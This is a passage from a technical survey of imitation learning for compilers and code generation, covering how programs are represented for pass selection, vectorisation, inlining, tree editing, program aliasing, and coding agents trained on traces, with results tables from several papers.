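The test used 4,683 programs from 14 collections. None of the programs had been used to choose the sequences or train the learners, and four of the collections had not been used in training at all. Each learner ran its highest-ranked sequences until it had used 45 passes, usually three or four sequences, and kept the smallest version of the program. It could therefore make a few of the expert's measurements itself. The table shows the average reduction in instructions relative to -Oz, where negative numbers mean more instructions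 than -Oz.

| Training method | 56 counts | Program graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Value prediction | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on single passes | −16.3% | −10.0% |

The expert achieved 5.8 per cent. Running the most popular sequences on every program, with the same 45-pass limit, gave −7.5 per cent. So even the 56 counts carry a good deal of information about which sequences suit a program.

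The training target mattered more than how the code was described. Switching from cloning to value prediction added 1.2 points with counts and 2.6 with graphs. Switching from counts to graphs lost half a point under cloning and gained 0.9 under value prediction. These small differences could be partly chance, since each figure comes from only the model that did best on validation data. Reinforcement learning's poor results also have little to do with the features, because the same 56 counts worked well with the other two methods. Liang and colleagues suspect that good sequences were too rare for the reinforcement learner to find and that its estimates of future reward were inaccurate.

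The graph's advantage depended on how it recorded data types. In a standard ProGraML graph, a variable that holds a record with dozens of fields has one long text label listing them all. Programmers can define any number of record types, so a new program may contain labels that never occurred in training, and the network treats all of these as "unknown". Liang and colleagues replaced the long labels with small subgraphs built from basic types. Without this change, the result fell from 4.7 to −5.3 per cent, not far above the result of ignoring the program. Aliasing probably explains much of the drop, since variables of very different types would share the label "unknown". Hiding the information attached to the graph's edges, such as whether an edge shows data flow or control flow, lowered the result by only 0.3 points.

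### Counts compared with the full compiled code

In *Compiler-R1*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two descriptions more directly. They fine-tuned two copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen language model on more than 10,000 functions. Both copies learned to write out a good pass sequence, one from AutoPhase's 56 counts and the other from the full text of the IR. The researchers tested both on 100 other functions and scored each by the average share of a function's original instructions that its passes removed.

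| How the model chose a sequence | 56 counts | Full IR |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 0.4314 | 0.4321 |
| One random sample | 0.3609 | 0.3921 |
| Best of 10 samples | 0.4620 | 0.4643 |
| Best of 40 samples | 0.4837 | 0.4795 |
| Best of 50 samples | 0.4819 | 0.4810 |

Most of the differences between the two columns are too small to interpret. The first column drops by 0.0018 from 40 to 50 samples. This drop must come from chance variation between separate sets, because adding ten samples to the same 40 can't make the best one worse. Several of the differences between counts and IR are about the same size.

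The result for one random sample stands out because the counts are 0.03 behind. Policy averaging is a possible reason, since a random draw may pick a sequence that suits a different function with similar counts. Taking the best of 40 samples closes the gap, but it requires compiling and measuring 40 versions, which is how the expert works.

Counts come this close partly because one of the 56 features is the total number of instructions, which the passes are supposed to reduce. Other features count the instructions that reserve, read or write memory. A compiler's first translation typically keeps every variable in memory, and later passes remove many of these instructions, so their counts indicate how far a program can shrink. Pan and colleagues also suggest that counts help because they leave out variable names and the order of functions.

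Counts are also better suited to choosing compiler passes than to repairing code. Programs P and Q have the same AutoPhase counts, but each consists of one addition and one multiplication, so the same sequence of passes will probably suit both. A learner that had to submit P and edit Q could not tell them apart from the counts and would have to guess. Mistakes are also less serious in a compiler, because passes are designed to preserve what a program does. A bad sequence only makes the program larger, whereas a bad repair makes it wrong. A learner's success with counts in a compiler is therefore weak evidence that counts would suffice for repair.

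Counts may also be less informative for other compiler goals. Running time, for example, depends on how often each instruction runs, but an instruction inside a loop adds no more to the count than one outside it. *MileStone* (Sadr and Alidoost Nia, 2026) uses program graphs to predict running time, energy use and code size, although it learns by reinforcement instead of imitation. An example in the paper also shows why the state should include the goal. One pass sequence gives a program that runs in 1.2 seconds and uses 5 joules, while another gives 1.4 seconds and 2 joules. The second is the right choice for a battery-powered device, but the program's code doesn't show that saving energy is the goal.

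### Vectorisation and inlining

Some processors can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. *Vectorisation* rewrites code to use such instructions, and the compiler must decide which operations to pack together. In *Compiler auto-vectorization with imitation learning*, Mendis, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a graph neural network to imitate an expert solver that searches for the packing with the shortest estimated running time.

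The expert in this case is a solver that works from the program and a cost model for its operations. It has no private observations, so its advantage is the amount of computation it can do. A learner that receives a complete graph of the program needs a fast approximation of that computation, but it doesn't have to guess hidden facts.

The learner's average saving, by LLVM's own cost estimates, was 22.6 per cent higher than that of LLVM's hand-written rules. On the NAS benchmarks, a set of scientific programs, the learner's code matched the speed of the solver's in five of seven applications. In another version of the abstract, Mendis and colleagues put the average speed-up over LLVM's vectoriser at 1.5 per cent. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast illustrates how a learner inherits its expert's goal. This solver minimises estimated cost, which can differ from running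 time.

Mendis's *Towards Automated Construction of Compiler Optimizations* (2020) also addresses that weakness, with a learned cost model that has less than half the error of Intel's hand-built one. He also designed the vectoriser so that every step leaves the code correct, which limits the damage from a poor imitation. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Compiler Auto-Vectorization with Imitation Learning* (2019) objected that the submitted paper gave no timings to show that the learner ran faster than the solver.

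*Inlining* replaces a function call with the body of the function. This can shrink a program by letting the compiler simplify the combined code, or enlarge it by duplicating the function body. *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* (Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin, 2024) imitates several existing inlining policies at once. For each module, which is roughly one source file, its method BC-Max compiles the code with every policy and imitates all the decisions of the policy that produced the smallest result. A program can involve tens of thousands of inlining decisions, and the only feedback from the compiler is the final size.

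The combined expert picks the winning policy for each module after compiling the module with all of them. The learner decides about one call at a time, using only that call's features. Two calls in different modules are therefore aliased if they have the same features but their modules' winning policies inlined only one of them.

Marinov and colleagues account for this in their theory with ε, the chance that even the best learner of the chosen type fails to reproduce the winning run on a random module. Their bound on the lost reward has one term that shrinks as the number of modules grows and another that is proportional to ε and, like the error floor, does not shrink with more data.

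The experiments used a search application with about 30,000 modules and Chrome for Android, a program of about 213 megabytes. Each experiment started from one policy trained by reinforcement learning, and each round of cloning added a new policy to the set of experts for the next round. In both cases, the learned policies produced smaller programs than the starting policy. Reversing the decisions a policy was least certain about increased the savings on the search application. On Chrome's modules, picking the best available policy for each module would have saved more space than the learner did, but the gap narrowed over the rounds.

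In this experiment, the learner's actions could also change the descriptions of code it received later. The compiler inlines in two stages, and the researchers recorded their training data after the old policy had completed the first. If the new policy ran both stages, the second stage could receive code unlike any in the training data. For the search application, the researchers therefore kept the old policy for the first stage.

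### Editing syntax trees

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Structural Edits via Incremental Tree Transformations*, trained a learner to edit C# programs. At each step, the learner deletes part of the program's syntax tree, adds a node, copies a piece of the original tree or stops. For example, it might change `x=list.ElementAt(i+1)` to `x=list[i+1]` by deleting the method call, adding a node for the brackets and filling in the list and the index.

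The expert is an algorithm that compares the current tree with the finished program and calculates a shortest series of edits between them. The learner receives the current tree, the history of its edits and a short vector that summarises the desired change, but never the finished program. Another network, the edit encoder, computes this vector from the versions of a program before and after an edit.

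The source of that pair makes a large difference. In one test, the vector comes from the edit the learner has to reproduce, so it can contain details of the answer. In a one-shot test, it comes from a different example of the same kind of edit, such as removing an unnecessary conversion to text somewhere else. The table gives the percentage of programs that each editor got exactly right. The GitHub edits come from the histories of 54 projects, and the rule-based edits from 16 automatic clean-up rules. The one-shot column is an average over the rules.

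| What the editor produces | What the edit encoder reads | GitHub, same edit | Rules, same edit | Rules, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program as tokens | Tokens | 67.40 | 87.07 | 20.64 |
| New program as a tree | Tokens | 57.13 | 79.48 | 28.49 |
| Series of tree edits | Tokens | 54.49 | 71.90 | 37.49 |
| New program as a tree | Tree edits | 67.06 | 82.35 | 36.17 |
| Series of tree edits | Tree edits | 69.35 | 91.59 | 36.10 |

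In the first three rows, the ranking reverses between the same-edit tests and the one-shot test. Yao and colleagues suggest that when the editor has to write the whole new program, the encoder tends to memorise the program's content. That content helps when the vector describes the same edit, but it is unnecessary when the learner has to make the same change in a different program. It is also less useful to an editor that produces only the changes.

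Whether two edits look alike also depends on how the code is described. In one of the paper's examples, the demonstration removes an unnecessary type conversion from a variable, and the new task is to remove one from a function call. The two edits are nearly the same as text but involve different parts of the syntax tree. The token-based editor got this case right, and the tree-based editors failed.

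The expert can label any tree the learner reaches, because it knows the target. Yao and colleagues used these labels to train the editor on its own mistakes. With a fifth of the training data, plain cloning got 42.3 per cent of the GitHub edits right, and the interactive method DAgger got 42.7. But the DAgger-trained editor made 11.5 edits per program on average instead of 7.5, because it sometimes got stuck deleting and restoring the same piece. A variant in which the expert corrects only the learner's final tree reached 43.9 per cent without the extra edits. With all the data, the three methods were within about one percentage point of each other.

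### Correct programs that the expert did not write

Yao and colleagues count an edit as right only if it reproduces the expert's program exactly. The usual training loss also measures the match to the expert's program, so if the specification is 2x + 2 and the expert wrote P, a learner that writes R gets a high loss even though R is correct. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, call this problem *program aliasing*. Program aliasing is almost the reverse of aliasing between states, because one state has several correct actions.

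A cloning learner with enough data and access to everything it has written so far could avoid producing faulty programs. If experts write P half the time and R half the time, it would learn to do the same, and both are correct. A learner with a poor description of its own partial program is more likely to produce faulty ones. Suppose its input is only the specification and the last two tokens. After it writes `; x *= 2 ; x +=`, as in R, the last two tokens are `x +=`, which P continues with 1 and R with 2. Half the time it will write 1, producing Q, a faulty program made from parts of two correct ones.

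Bunel and colleagues measured the effect in Karel, a teaching language whose programs move an agent around a grid. The learner receives five examples of a grid before and after a program runs, and must write a program that makes the same changes. The researchers first trained it by cloning on a million randomly generated programs. They then continued with reinforcement learning, which rewards any program that works on the five examples and an unseen sixth. The version in the second row of the table also encourages varied programs and short running times.

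| Training | Correct | Identical to the reference | Correct but different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 71.91% | 39.94% | 31.97% |
| Cloning, then reward | 77.12% | 32.17% | 44.95% |

The second learner resembles the expert less but solves more problems. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, the training moved from mimicry to emulation. With only 10,000 training programs, adding reinforcement learning after cloning raised the share of correct programs from 12.58 to 24.24 per cent. Cloning was still necessary, because reinforcement learning from scratch performed poorly. The learner trained only by cloning also kept a slight advantage when each learner could produce 50 programs instead of one. At least one of its programs was correct in 86.37 per cent of cases, compared with 85.38 per cent for the second learner.

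Xu, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Program Synthesis By Self-Learning*, faced the same problem in assembly code, the low-level instructions of a processor. Their demonstrations came from automatically generated programs, which could be clumsy, for example adding 4 and then subtracting 3. The learner sees the current and target values in the processor and its memory, but not the code it has written. This suits the task because two programs that have reached the same values need the same next steps. On problems generated with five-line programs, cloning solved 2 per cent, while a system that added reinforcement learning and a search over possible continuations solved 12 per cent. The search may account for part of that gain. On one-line problems, the system with these additions did worse than cloning.

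The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) presents rewards for passing tests as an effective answer to program aliasing, because all valid solutions receive the same reward. But some invalid programs receive it too, such as `; x += 5 ;` when the only test is x = 3. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong program can fit all the given examples.

### Rebuilding the expert's states from finished code

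*Imitation Learning for Code Generation via Recurrent State Space Embeddings*, by Gomez, Gruver and colleagues, addresses state correspondence in code more directly than the other work in this section. It is a student proposal for an assistant that fills in function bodies. The programmer supplies each function's input and output types, an English description and a diagram of which functions may call which others.

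The proposal splits each finished program into a series of decisions. At each point in a function, the state consists of the programmer's specification, the code of any helper functions and the part of the function written so far. The action is the next operation or function call. The same encoders turn the expert's and learner's states into vectors, and GAIL then trains the learner to make its state-action pairs resemble the expert's. Extra rewards encourage code that has consistent types and passes any available tests.

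A shared encoder keeps GAIL's discriminator from telling expert and learner apart by format, but it does not recover what the expert knew. The states are rebuilt as if the programmer wrote each function from beginning to end, but the programmer may have written the last line first, run the program and gone back to fix an error. The finished file contains neither the failed version nor the error message.

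The encoders could also lose details that determine the next action, because Gomez and colleagues train them to reconstruct their inputs from short vectors. The paper describes the data the approach would need, preferably from Google's code base, but reports no experiments, so it is not evidence that the approach works.

### Coding agents trained on traces

A *trace* is a record of an agent's work that can include its reasoning, the tools it used and their outputs. Developers train coding agents to continue such traces one step at a time. A trace that includes the expert's test output lets the learner connect an edit to the failure that prompted it. But even a complete trace can mislead a learner that will not have the same tools when it works alone.

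In the main system in *Compiler-R1*, the learner imitates traces that contain an answer but not the information used to find it. For each training program, Pan and colleagues generated 100 pass sequences from combinations of passes that work well together, measured them all and kept the best. They then composed a trace in which an agent starts with this sequence, measures it with a tool and decides whether to accept it. The learner receives the 56 counts and the initial number of instructions, and has to produce a sequence without the measurements of the 100 alternatives.

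These traces probably contain few bad first guesses, since each begins with the best sequence found by a search. The learner's own guesses are much worse. A model with 7 billion weights, trained separately to write the best sequence directly, produced code 14.78 per cent larger than -Oz on average when it had one attempt. An agent that guesses this badly needs a way to recover, and the instructions tell it to call a second tool, which searches for a better sequence, and to fall back on -Oz if that fails.

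Pan and colleagues trained their agents first on 800 traces and then with reinforcement learning, in which the agents called the tools and received real replies. The table shows how often agents of three sizes followed the required steps on 335 test programs.

| Training | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 41.08% | 2.72% | 9.50% |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning | 79.69% | 42.61% | 96.71% |

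The smallest model reached only 8.92 per cent with reinforcement learning without the traces. The agents seem to have learned a procedure from the traces that they could rarely carry out until they had practised it with real feedback. However, there were only 800 traces, so the low figures in the first row may reflect too little training as much as any mismatch of information.

After both stages, the largest agent reduced code size by 8.46 per cent relative to -Oz, compared with 4.66 per cent for the model that wrote sequences directly and kept the best of 40 attempts. It also took 26 seconds per program instead of 55. But only the agent could call the search tool, so the comparison doesn't show how much it had learned about choosing sequences. The 3-billion-weight agent often broke the rules by calling the search tool without first measuring a guess of its own, yet it reduced code size by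 5.12 per cent, compared with 3.87 per cent for the 1.5-billion-weight agent, which followed the rules more closely.
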